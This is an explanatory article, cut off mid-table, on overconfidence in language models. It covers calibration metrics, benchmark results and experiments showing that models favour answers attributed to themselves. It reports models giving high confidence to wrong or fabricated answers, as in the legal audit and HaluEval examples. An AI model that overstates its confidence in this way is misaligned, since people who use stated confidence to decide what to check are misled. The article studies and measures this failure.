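# Overconfidence in language models that assess their own answers or debate another model

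## What it means for a model to be overconfident

A language model is overconfident when the average probability it assigns to its answers is higher than the share of those answers that are right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from psychology, where researchers apply it to people. The definition applies regardless of what happens inside the model, so measuring overconfidence requires only a set of answers, a probability for each, and a way to find out which answers are right. Researchers have looked for overconfidence in models that rate an answer they have just given, review and revise their own work, or argue against another model.

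*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), an audit of legal answers, gives a clear example of overconfidence. Its Case 51 depended on whether a 2018 amendment to a statute applied retrospectively. The question was unsettled because an earlier ruling on it had been withdrawn, but Meta AI, Meta's assistant, missed the withdrawal and treated the point as settled. It rated its confidence 10 on a scale of 1 to 10. Across the whole audit, 31.7% of Meta AI's conclusions were both wrong and rated 9 or 10.

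Overconfidence matters in practice because people and software use stated confidence to decide which answers to check. A lawyer who rereads only the answers rated below 8 would never open Case 51. As ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Confidence Bench*, a system can send low-confidence questions to a stronger model, decline to answer them, or pass them to a person. Each of these arrangements fails without warning when a wrong answer has a high confidence rating. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested models on financial due diligence, where an analyst signs the memo and is accountable for it, while the model that assembled the evidence faces no penalty.

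### Three ways to get a confidence value

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to prompt it for an answer and the probability that the answer is correct. The probability it writes is its *stated confidence*. The wording of the prompt varies a good deal between studies. Michael and colleagues asked for a number between 0 and 1 for every option of a multiple-choice question, and rescaled the numbers when they did not add up to 1. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the researchers showed each model its own earlier answer and had it pick one of ten labelled classes, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0).

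Researchers can ask any commercial model to state its confidence as a number, because they only need to send text and read the reply. But the number is itself generated text. ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that it may partly reflect how the prompt is framed and the model's tendency to follow instructions, as well as its uncertainty about the answer.

Another way is to read the model's output probabilities directly. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word), and before each token it computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Token-probability confidence* is the probability that this output distribution gives to the answer the model chose. For an answer of *m* tokens, researchers often take the geometric mean:

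$$c_{\text{token}} = \left[\prod_{t=1}^{m} p(x_t \mid \text{preceding text})\right]^{1/m}$$

The *m*-th root keeps a long answer from scoring low merely because it is long. The method needs access to the probabilities, which companies often withhold for their commercial models.

Measuring confidence from token probabilities also requires choosing what text precedes the answer, and this choice can make the same answers look underconfident or overconfident. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had given on four question-answering datasets and measured the token probabilities of those answers after different preceding text. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer, which also asked for a probability. The average score was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of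 model and dataset after the bare question, and above accuracy in all 20 after the original prompt. This happens partly because a token probability measures how likely a particular wording is, and a correct answer may have several wordings.

Some methods ask the model to rate its answer but measure its confidence from the probabilities it gives to possible ratings. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) describes one called P(True), in which the researcher asks the model to mark its own answer 0 or 1, then ignores the mark and reads the probability the model gave to writing "1". *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a finer-grained version, in which the model begins a confidence score with "0." and the researcher averages the ten possible next digits, weighted by their probabilities.

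The remaining approach is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the generation, and count how often the answers agree. If *k* samples produce answers $a_1, \dots, a_k$ and the most common one is $\hat{a}$, the confidence is

$$c_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[a_j = \hat{a}]$$

where the bracket counts 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. This needs no access to the model's probabilities, but it multiplies the cost by *k* and requires a rule for when two differently worded answers count as the same. The result also depends on how the researcher draws the samples. Many systems discard the less likely tokens before drawing, which pushes the answers towards agreement. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) raises this as an objection to the whole method, since the agreement may then reflect the settings more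 than the model, and recommends drawing in exact proportion to the model's own probabilities.

A more basic problem with measuring confidence by agreement is that a model can be consistently wrong. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, wrote questions whose answers depend on a definition that the model does not see. For example, a contract might define "Trademarks" as only the names in one exhibit, but a reader shown a single clause would assume the ordinary, broader meaning. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 such questions wrong on an invented vocabulary. Wu and Xiao then drew ten more answers to each question. On 93 of the 229, all ten repeated the same wrong answer, so counting agreement would have given those errors a confidence of 100%.

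### How researchers measure the gap

Two hypothetical models each answer ten questions and get seven right. Model A states 90% confidence in every answer. Model B states 95% confidence in six answers, all of them right, and 40% in the other four, one of which is right. Model B is clearly more useful, and the standard measures differ in how much of this advantage they reflect.

Write $c_i$ for the confidence in answer *i*, let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *n* be the number of answers. *Calibration* is agreement between confidence and frequency: of the answers that carry 80% confidence, 80% are right, and likewise for every other value the model uses. *Overconfidence* is mean confidence minus accuracy, when the difference is positive:

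$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)$$

A's overconfidence is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. B's mean confidence is 0.73, so its overconfidence is only 0.03. That figure slightly understates B's miscalibration, because B's confidence is 5 points too low on the six sure answers and 15 points too high on the four doubtful ones, and these errors partly cancel.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) prevents the cancelling. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin without its sign, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in the bin:

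$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b\,\bigr|$$

All of A's answers fall in one bin, so its ECE is again 0.20. For B it is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09. The usual choice is ten bins of equal width, though Michael and colleagues added an eleventh for answers at exactly 100%. The choice can change the result, which is one reason ffrench-Constant and colleagues prefer the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

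$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. Each of A's right answers adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81, for a total of 2.50 and a score of 0.25. A model that wrote 50% beside every answer would get the same score. B scores 0.086. If an answer has a true chance *p* of being right and the model writes *c*, the expected squared error is $(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, which is smallest when *c* equals *p*. A model therefore cannot improve its expected score by writing a number higher or lower than *p*. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

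*Discrimination* is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), and its meaning is simpler than its name: pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. With $n_1$ right answers and $n_0$ wrong ones,

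$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i\ \text{right}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr)$$

Every pair in A is a tie, so A scores 0.5, the same as chance. B has 7 × 3 = 21 pairs. The right answer has the higher number in 18 of them and ties in the other 3. Counting each tie as half gives 19.5 / 21 = 0.93. AUROC becomes unreliable when there are few wrong answers. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.884 for claims in model-written biographies, but only five of the 88 claims it could decide were false, and the paper treats the result as descriptive.

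Grading mistakes affect all four measures, because a correct answer given with high confidence but marked wrong looks like overconfidence. The same paper found that a strict text-matching rule had, among other cases, marked "Hazell" wrong because the key read "James Hazell". Correcting these cases raised measured accuracy by four points for a DeepSeek model and three for Claude Sonnet. Sánchez had the same problem on a larger scale. On the version of his test that hid the evidence among irrelevant documents, 72% of the six models' wrong answers under the original grading had a confidence of 80 or more. A provisional regrading that accepted more correct phrasings lowered this share to about 50%. Many confident errors remained, but the exact size of a measured gap depends on how the study graded its answers.

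### What a shift can repair

Since A is right 70% of the time, its confidence scores could be corrected by replacing every 90% with 70%. B's scores could be adjusted the same way, by changing 95% to 100% and 40% to 25%.

| | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Model A, lowered to 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.086 | 0.93 |
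| Model B, adjusted | 0 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.93 |

Both models are now perfectly calibrated on these ten questions, but A's confidence still doesn't help find its errors. A reviewer who checks every answer with confidence below 80% would check none of the original A's answers and miss three errors. After A's confidence is lowered, the reviewer would check all ten. With B, before or after adjustment, the reviewer would check four answers and catch all three errors.

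The Brier scores show where the difference lies. If one groups the answers by the confidence they carry, the score splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}(c_g - \text{acc}_g)^2 \;+\; \sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,\text{acc}_g(1-\text{acc}_g)$$

The left-hand sum is miscalibration, and choosing better confidence values can bring it to zero. The right-hand sum depends only on how the model has sorted its answers into groups. A puts all its answers in one group, so its right-hand sum is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and changing the confidence value for that group won't lower it.

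So a shift can correct calibration if there is a record of past answers to fit it to and the new questions resemble the old ones, but it can't correct discrimination. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, as Kim and Kang point out, so an adjustment that keeps the order doesn't change it. A low ECE on its own is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence is useful.

Model A exaggerates the behavior of real models only slightly. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that, when asked for a percentage, report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Larger models can do something similar. In Sánchez's easier condition, where the model received only the documents that held the answer, GPT-5.6 Sol rated all 123 of its answers between 90 and 100 and got 82.9%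 right. Those answers came from 41 questions asked three times each, so the effective sample is smaller than 123. Claude Fable 5 spread its ratings more widely on the same questions.

Better discrimination has to come from information that separates the right answers from the wrong ones. Wu and Xiao found suggestive evidence of this when they tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that returns a confidence score with each answer. On contract questions without the relevant definition, the score separated Jev's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.636. When the prompt included a short explanation of the term, drafted from the contract, the AUROC was 0.868. The explanation also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the comparison does not show that the model became better at judging a fixed set of answers.

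### Two kinds of debate

"Debate" covers two quite different experiments in this literature, and high confidence does not mean the same thing in both.

In an *assigned-side debate*, each model must defend a side that the experimenter gave it, and one side wins. The format descends from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed training AI systems on a zero-sum game. Two agents state their answers and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The agents choose what to argue, and may even argue for the same answer, so that the game doesn't reward fooling the judge. Irving and colleagues fixed the roles in advance only for experiments, such as one with images of handwritten digits in which one player was honest and the other had to lie.

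Researchers can check for overconfidence in a zero-sum debate without an answer key. Because exactly one side wins, the two debaters' probabilities of winning must add up to 100%. If both debaters put their own chance at 75%, the pair is overconfident by an average of 25 percentage points whoever wins, since only half of them can win. The check can't show which debater is overconfident in a given debate.

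In an *answer-revision debate*, several models answer the same question separately, read each other's answers, and may change their own over one or more rounds. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du et al., 2023) introduced this design as a way to get more accurate answers. The questions usually have a known answer, so researchers can compare confidence with accuracy before and after the exchange, and can see whether a model gave up a right answer or kept a wrong one. No model is told to defend a position, as it would be in a debate with assigned sides, where some of the confidence a model states may come from playing the part.

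## Tests that compare stated confidence with known answers

The most direct check for overconfidence compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy on questions that have known answers. ffrench-Constant and colleagues trace this design to 2022 work by Kadavath and colleagues, who found that models can express calibrated confidence when given a suitable prompt. In 2023, Tian and colleagues showed that asking a model for a probability gives useful estimates even when researchers can't see its token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues found in the same year that the stated numbers were often too high, though more capable models tended to do better. Later tests use the same method, but their results vary greatly with the questions used.

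### Overconfidence grows with difficulty

Michael and colleagues committed in advance to a set of analyses, then tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025. The five reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. The other six, which the researchers call chat models, were DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. They report that the models stated 88% confidence on average and got 79% of the questions right. Weighting the paper's per-model results by the number of questions in each set gives about 81% and 72% instead, so the exact levels are uncertain, but the gap is 9 points either way.

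The models were overconfident on some of the sets in that average and underconfident on others. The table averages the paper's per-model results over the eleven models, with each gap rounded separately.

| Question set | Task | Questions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from the US law school admission test | 86 | 84% | 59% | +25 |
| HaluEval | Rating supplied answers, about half of them wrong | 1,790 | 69% | 52% | +17 |
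| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 2,503 | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| LifeEval | Predicting a person's age at death | 751 | 61% | 53% | +7 |
| SciQ | Science questions | 995 | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension from the US college admission test | 173 | 82% | 94% | −12 |

The logic puzzles show the pattern most clearly because accuracy on them varied widely between models. GPT-4o and o3 stated similar confidence on average, 86% and 82%, but GPT-4o solved 36% of the puzzles and o3 solved 97%. GPT-4o was therefore overconfident by 50 percentage points, and o3 was underconfident by 15. The sample is small because the researchers kept only the 86 puzzles, out of 230, for which all eleven models returned a usable answer.

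For HaluEval, unlike the other sets, the researchers supplied the answers from the dataset, told the model that each answer was its own, and asked how likely it was to be right. Accuracy on this set is the share of supplied answers that were correct, so it is the same for every model. Claude Sonnet 4 gave these answers 96% confidence on average, although nearly half were deliberate fabrications. o3 gave them 54% on average and had an ECE of only 0.02.

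Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, and they call this the *hard-easy effect*. Some of them regard it as largely a statistical artefact. Suppose that a model's stated confidence responds to its chance of being right, but too weakly. If *p* is its accuracy on a set of questions, its mean confidence might be

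$$\bar{c} = a + bp, \qquad 0 < b < 1$$

Suppose a model's average confidence on a set of questions is $a + bp$, where $p$ is the share it answers correctly. Its overconfidence is $a - (1-b)p$, which falls as the questions get easier. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.4$, its confidence is 66% on a set it gets 40% right, which is 26 points too high, and 88% on a set it gets 95% right, which is 7 points too low. The same formula produces both errors, so overconfidence on hard questions doesn't require a special tendency to exaggerate on them.

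Random error in the confidence values is enough to produce such a weak response. The scale stops at 100%, so an error can only lower the confidence of an answer that is certain to be right. When an answer is almost certain to be wrong, an error has more room to raise its confidence than to lower it.

I find it useful to separate two consequences of this view, but Michael and colleagues accept only part of it.

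They agree that the 9-point average partly reflects how many hard questions the test contained, so a test with more reading comprehension and fewer logic puzzles would have produced a smaller average. They add that a model would be overconfident even without noise if it lacked relevant knowledge and had no sign that it was missing, which can happen. Even if the effect is an artefact, a person who sees GPT-4o state 86% confidence in its answer to a logic puzzle is still badly misinformed about how likely that answer is to be correct.

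### A test in which the true probability is known

Comparing results across question sets can't isolate the effect of difficulty, because sets such as reading comprehension and logic puzzles also differ in many other ways. Michael and colleagues wrote LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the subject the same. A typical question describes an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model guesses his age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

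The researchers scored the guesses with life tables from the US Social Security Administration. These give $q_i$, the chance that a person of a given sex who reaches age *i* dies at that age. If the person has reached age *a*, and the model guesses *k* with a margin of *r* years, the true probability is

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} q_i \prod_{j=a}^{i-1} (1-q_j)$$

The product is the chance of surviving from age *a* to age *i*, and the sum adds the chances of dying at each age within the margin. The researchers could use the tables to calculate the success rate of the best possible guess, and so rank the questions by difficulty before any model answered them.

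With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average when the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% when the true probability was 92.0%. The hard-easy effect appears here too, on questions that differ only in age, sex and margin.

Reasoning models did much better than chat models. Their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for chat models, and the correlation between stated confidence and true probability was 0.94, compared with 0.48. The researchers also measured how quickly overconfidence rose with difficulty. A slope near 1 means that confidence hardly changes with difficulty, and a slope near 0 means that it falls about as fast as the chance of success. The slope averaged 0.168 for reasoning models and 0.732 for chat models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so it stated much the same confidence whether it had a margin of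 one year or twenty.

Some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from memory. The life tables are public, and a model that has memorized them can work out the right confidence without being able to judge its own uncertainty. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to search the models' written reasoning for specific values from the tables. It found strong evidence of such values in 50% of o3's answers and about 71% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Memory is less likely to explain Claude Sonnet 3.7's results. The search found no sign of the tables in 692 of its 751 answers, and its expected calibration error (ECE) on those was still 0.037. The hard-easy effect also remained after the researchers removed every suspect answer.

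### Scores on private questions

Memorization is less of a concern in ConfidenceBench, the test that ffrench-Constant and colleagues built, because its 200 multiple-choice questions are private and the first author wrote them without help from a language model. They fall into four equal groups:

- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over
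- calculations in which one slip gives a plausible wrong answer
- recall of a specific word from a well-known book
- "unknowable" questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day

The researchers asked each of 15 models every question three times. They compared the models' Brier scores with 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence each time. The guesser is right a quarter of the time, for a score of 0.75² = 0.5625, and wrong three quarters of the time, for a score of 0.25² = 0.0625. Five of the 15 models scored worse than the guesser.

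That comparison is harsh on the models because a guesser, which is usually wrong, gets a good Brier score by stating low confidence. A model with 67% accuracy that wrote 67% beside every answer would be perfectly calibrated, yet its score would be 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.22, which is also worse than the guesser's 0.1875. A fairer comparison for each model is the score it would get by writing its own overall accuracy beside every answer. The last column below gives that score, calculated from the accuracies in the paper.

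| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if confidence always equalled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
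| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Of the five models that failed the researchers' comparison, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed this one. The confidence values from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did about as well as a single well-chosen number would have. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse. Nearly all its confidence values were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it was most overconfident on the spatial and word-recall questions.

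Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four groups of questions. Its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones well, which is why its Brier score is so far below the figure in the last column. Anthropic's models improved steadily, and the score for Opus fell from 0.191 in version 4.1 to 0.149 in 4.5 and 0.103 in 4.6. Among Google's models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worse than both Gemini 2.5 models, although it is newer. In the GPT-5 family, the score was 0.141 at the lowest reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at the highest. The difference between the last two is within the variation from run to run.

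The human figure comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. ffrench-Constant and colleagues note that two models beat this person's Brier score, but the margin was only 0.002, and the models' scores varied by more than that between runs. One person's score also can't show how well people in general would do.

### Questions with no right answer to choose

Doctors often have to decide with incomplete information, and a model that advises them should become less confident when something is missing. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) used 500 questions from Indian medical entrance examinations to test whether GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, do this.

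In the first experiment, the researchers left the questions intact and added warnings of increasing strength, from a note that some clinical details might be incomplete to one that the information might be insufficient to diagnose with certainty. Mean confidence barely changed, falling from 90.9% without a warning to 89.5% with the strongest one for GPT-4o, and from 80.9% to 79.8% for GPT-5. The researchers interpret this as a failure to take in uncertainty, but accuracy barely changed either, since the warnings removed nothing from the questions. If a model is right equally often with and without a warning, there is no reason for its confidence to fall.

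The size of the gap between each model's confidence and its accuracy is more informative than how the gap changed between warnings. GPT-5 was slightly underconfident under every warning, with accuracy between 82% and 84%. GPT-4o was overconfident by 9 to 13 percentage points. Mistral-7B stated at least 97% confidence throughout but got only half the questions right.

The warnings had some effect on the most dangerous errors, which are wrong answers given with high confidence. These made up 24.8% of GPT-4o-mini's answers with no warning and 16.2% with the strongest warning, although the model's mean confidence fell by only four points. A small drop in confidence can move many errors below the cutoff for high confidence, so the change in the mean can understate a warning's effect.

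In the second experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They counted a model as right only if it chose this option.

| | Chose "insufficient information" | Mean confidence | Wrong with confidence above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
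| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 15.6% | 97.0% | 82.8% |

GPT-5 chose the new option half as often as GPT-4o but made fewer than half as many confident errors. Its mean confidence was 12 points lower than on the intact questions, while GPT-4o's was about 5 points lower. A test that counted only how often a model declined to answer would have ranked GPT-4o well ahead. The figures for LLaMA-3-8B need some caution because the paper reports a larger share of its answers as wrong and highly confident than as wrong overall (79.8%).

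The two open models also stated confidence far higher than their token probabilities. LLaMA-3-8B stated 97% on average, but the probability it gave to its chosen option averaged 28%, barely more than an even split among four options. GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 86%, and the probability it gave to its chosen option averaged 88%.

This experiment is a weaker test of missing clinical information than its title suggests, because the researchers removed an answer option and left every clinical fact in place. If a model worked out the correct diagnosis and didn't find it among the options, it would have some reason not to answer that the information was insufficient. An option such as "none of these" would have fitted better, and deleting a symptom or a test result would have been closer to what doctors face.

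ConfidenceBench's unknowable questions produced the opposite result. The stronger models usually gave 25% confidence, the correct figure for a pure guess, but they were right more often than that. One likely reason is that the prompt defined 25 as a random guess among the four options.

### How far the questions and the prompt decide the result

The clearest evidence that the choice of questions matters comes from models that have taken two very different tests. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, introduced a set of expert-level academic questions from specialists around the world. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the leaderboard for this exam, explains that the organizers considered a question only if several leading models had failed it. It reports each model's accuracy along with a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error:

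$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,(\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b)^2}$$

This measure resembles ECE but gives more weight to large gaps. The wiki article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists results from February 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 45.9% and a calibration error of 50 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 had an accuracy of 34.4% and a calibration error of 46 points. These two models had the best Brier scores on ConfidenceBench, where their ECEs were below 9 points.

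The difference in formulas can't account for this. No gap can exceed 1, so an RMS error of 0.50 implies an ECE of at least 0.25 with the same bins. The difficulty of the questions probably explains most of it. Questions that earlier models failed are likely to have wrong answers that look convincing to later models too. Errors in the answer key may also contribute. The same article cites an investigation by the research organization FutureHouse, which suggested that about 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect.

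Calibration on *Humanity's Last Exam* has improved, though less than it appears from the raw numbers. When the exam came out, the models had calibration errors above 80 points and accuracy below 10%. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported significantly lower errors for those two models than for their predecessors. On the August 2025 version of Scale AI's leaderboard for the exam, the most accurate entry had 25.3% accuracy and an error of 50. By late 2026, the top entry had 54.8% accuracy and an error of 39.

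But a model that is right more often has less room to be overconfident. At 25.3% accuracy, a model that stated 100% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error of 75, so an error of 50 is well below that. At 54.8% accuracy, such a model would have an error of only 45, and the top entry's 39 is close to it. The second entry, with 46.5% accuracy and an error of 20, is much better calibrated. Falling calibration error on this exam therefore doesn't establish that models have become better at judging their own answers.

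Figures for the newest models are less complete. Scale Labs reports an accuracy of 46.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 but does not report its calibration error. GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident in Sánchez's due-diligence test.

These tests also use different prompts. The ConfidenceBench prompt called for one whole number and included a sample reply with a probability of 75, while Michael and colleagues asked for a probability for every option on their multiple-choice sets. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark in which Yang, Tsai and Yamada found that prompt design substantially affects calibration. A difference of a few points between models tested in separate studies could therefore come from the prompts alone.

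All these tests also record confidence only once, before anyone has questioned the answer. Two models with the same ECE could therefore respond to an objection in opposite ways, one dropping to 40% confidence and the other rising to 95%. The tests cannot show whether a model trusts an answer more because the answer is its own. Michael and colleagues came close to testing this with HaluEval, where they told each model that it had given the supplied answer earlier. But they said this about every answer, so they could not compare the results with confidence in the same answers attributed to someone else.

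## Experiments that change only whose answer it is

To make the comparison that HaluEval lacked, researchers can keep the question and answer fixed and change only whether the answer appears to be the model's own. If nothing else differs, any change in the model's behavior is due to the attribution.

Language models suit this design better than people do, because people remember having answered a question. A chat model's only record of a conversation is the text it receives with each new message, in which markers separate the user's turns from the model's. A researcher can therefore erase the model's earlier answer, replace it with a different one or move it into the user's turn.

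### Showing or hiding the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. A typical question was whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. For their main model, Gemma 3 12B, they set the wrong option 50% above or below the true value, which kept accuracy at about 75%. Each trial had two turns:

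1. The model chose an option, and the researchers recorded its token-probability confidence in that choice.
2. The researchers sent the question again, followed by a second message. The model's first answer either stood in the conversation or had "xx" in its place.
3. The second message described another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. This adviser agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or had its own answer replaced by "xx".
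4. The model gave a final answer, and the researchers recorded its confidence in the option it had chosen first, even if it had now switched.

The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could assign it any accuracy and any answer. Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions under each of the 36 combinations. Its raw probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers first used a separate set of 40,000 questions to rescale them and bring confidence closer to accuracy.

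Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible, averaged across three quite different situations.

| Advice | Changed answer, first answer hidden | Changed answer, first answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% | 0% |
| Agrees with first answer | near 0% | 0% |
| Opposes first answer | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

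The 12% figure follows from the other numbers in its column. It is the baseline, since the model saw neither its old answer nor any advice. The model switched answers on these trials only because the researchers sampled its answers with some randomness and had slightly changed the prompt. When the model could see its first answer, this switching stopped completely.

Confidence also rose when the answer was visible. Without advice, the model has received no new information about the city, so its confidence in its first choice should not change. On average, confidence stayed within 0.001 of its original level when the answer was hidden, but was 0.21 too high when the answer was visible.

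### Testing whether authorship is the cause

A visible answer could affect the model regardless of whose it is, most simply because the model copies any answer it finds in the conversation. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by asking the model to pick the even number out of two, a task it always gets right. They then replaced its correct answer with the wrong one and left that visible. The model changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers, so it was not merely copying. It still kept the wrong answer in about a quarter of trials, although some of those trials may have included advice supporting it.

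Another possible explanation is that text in the prompt outweighs knowledge the model has to recall from training. The researchers invented cities with four-letter names and listed all 400 latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts and the earlier answer were both there. The bias was about as large as before. The model changed 33.2% of answers when they were hidden and 17.2% when they were visible.

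The most direct test of authorship kept the first answer but attributed it to another language model of similar size. The effect disappeared. The model changed 31.3% of answers when they were hidden and 33.2% when they were visible, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that the attribution matters, but the researchers also told the model that the other model's accuracy was unknown, and they gave no such warning about its own answers. Repeating the test with the same wording about accuracy for both would show how much of this change came from the warning.

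The other models that could follow the advice also kept their answers more often when those answers were visible. One of them, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview, changed 42.6% of hidden answers and 18.1% of visible ones. That result comes from 150 questions per condition, and OpenAI does not release the probabilities needed to measure the model's confidence. Kumaran and colleagues published a version of the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026.

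### How much advice should change a model's confidence

The experiment also allows a comparison with ideal reasoning, because the researchers stated how accurate the adviser was. Suppose a model has confidence *c* in its first answer and an adviser with accuracy *r* picks the other option. Bayes' rule gives the confidence the model should have afterwards:

$$c' = \frac{c\,(1-r)}{c\,(1-r) + (1-c)\,r}$$

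The numerator is the chance that the model is right and the adviser is wrong. The denominator adds the chance that the model is wrong and the adviser is right, since exactly one of them is right when they disagree about a question with two options.

As an illustration, take a model with 0.80 confidence and an opposing adviser that is 70% accurate:

$$c' = \frac{0.80 \times 0.30}{0.80 \times 0.30 + 0.20 \times 0.70} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63$$

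In this example, the model should lose 17 points of confidence and keep its answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that when the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma 3 12B's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have. At that rate, the model's confidence would fall from 0.80 to about 0.37, which is below 0.5, so it would switch to an answer that is probably wrong. The factor of 2.58 is an average over many trials, and the actual change depended on the starting confidence and the adviser's accuracy.

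Agreement had no comparable effect. If the same adviser had agreed, confidence should have risen from 0.80 to 0.90. Gemma's response to agreement was only about 1.1 times the correct size, which would take it to 0.91. Even an ideal reasoner at 0.80 loses more confidence from disagreement than it gains from agreement, so a difference in the raw size of the two changes would not prove much. The asymmetry remains when each change is compared with Bayes' rule, which accounts for this.

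The confidence level at which the model switched answers shows the same thing. According to the formula, a model should switch only when its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. The researchers measured the confidence below which Gemma actually switched more than half the time, again with the first answer hidden.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch below | Switched more than half the time below |
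|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
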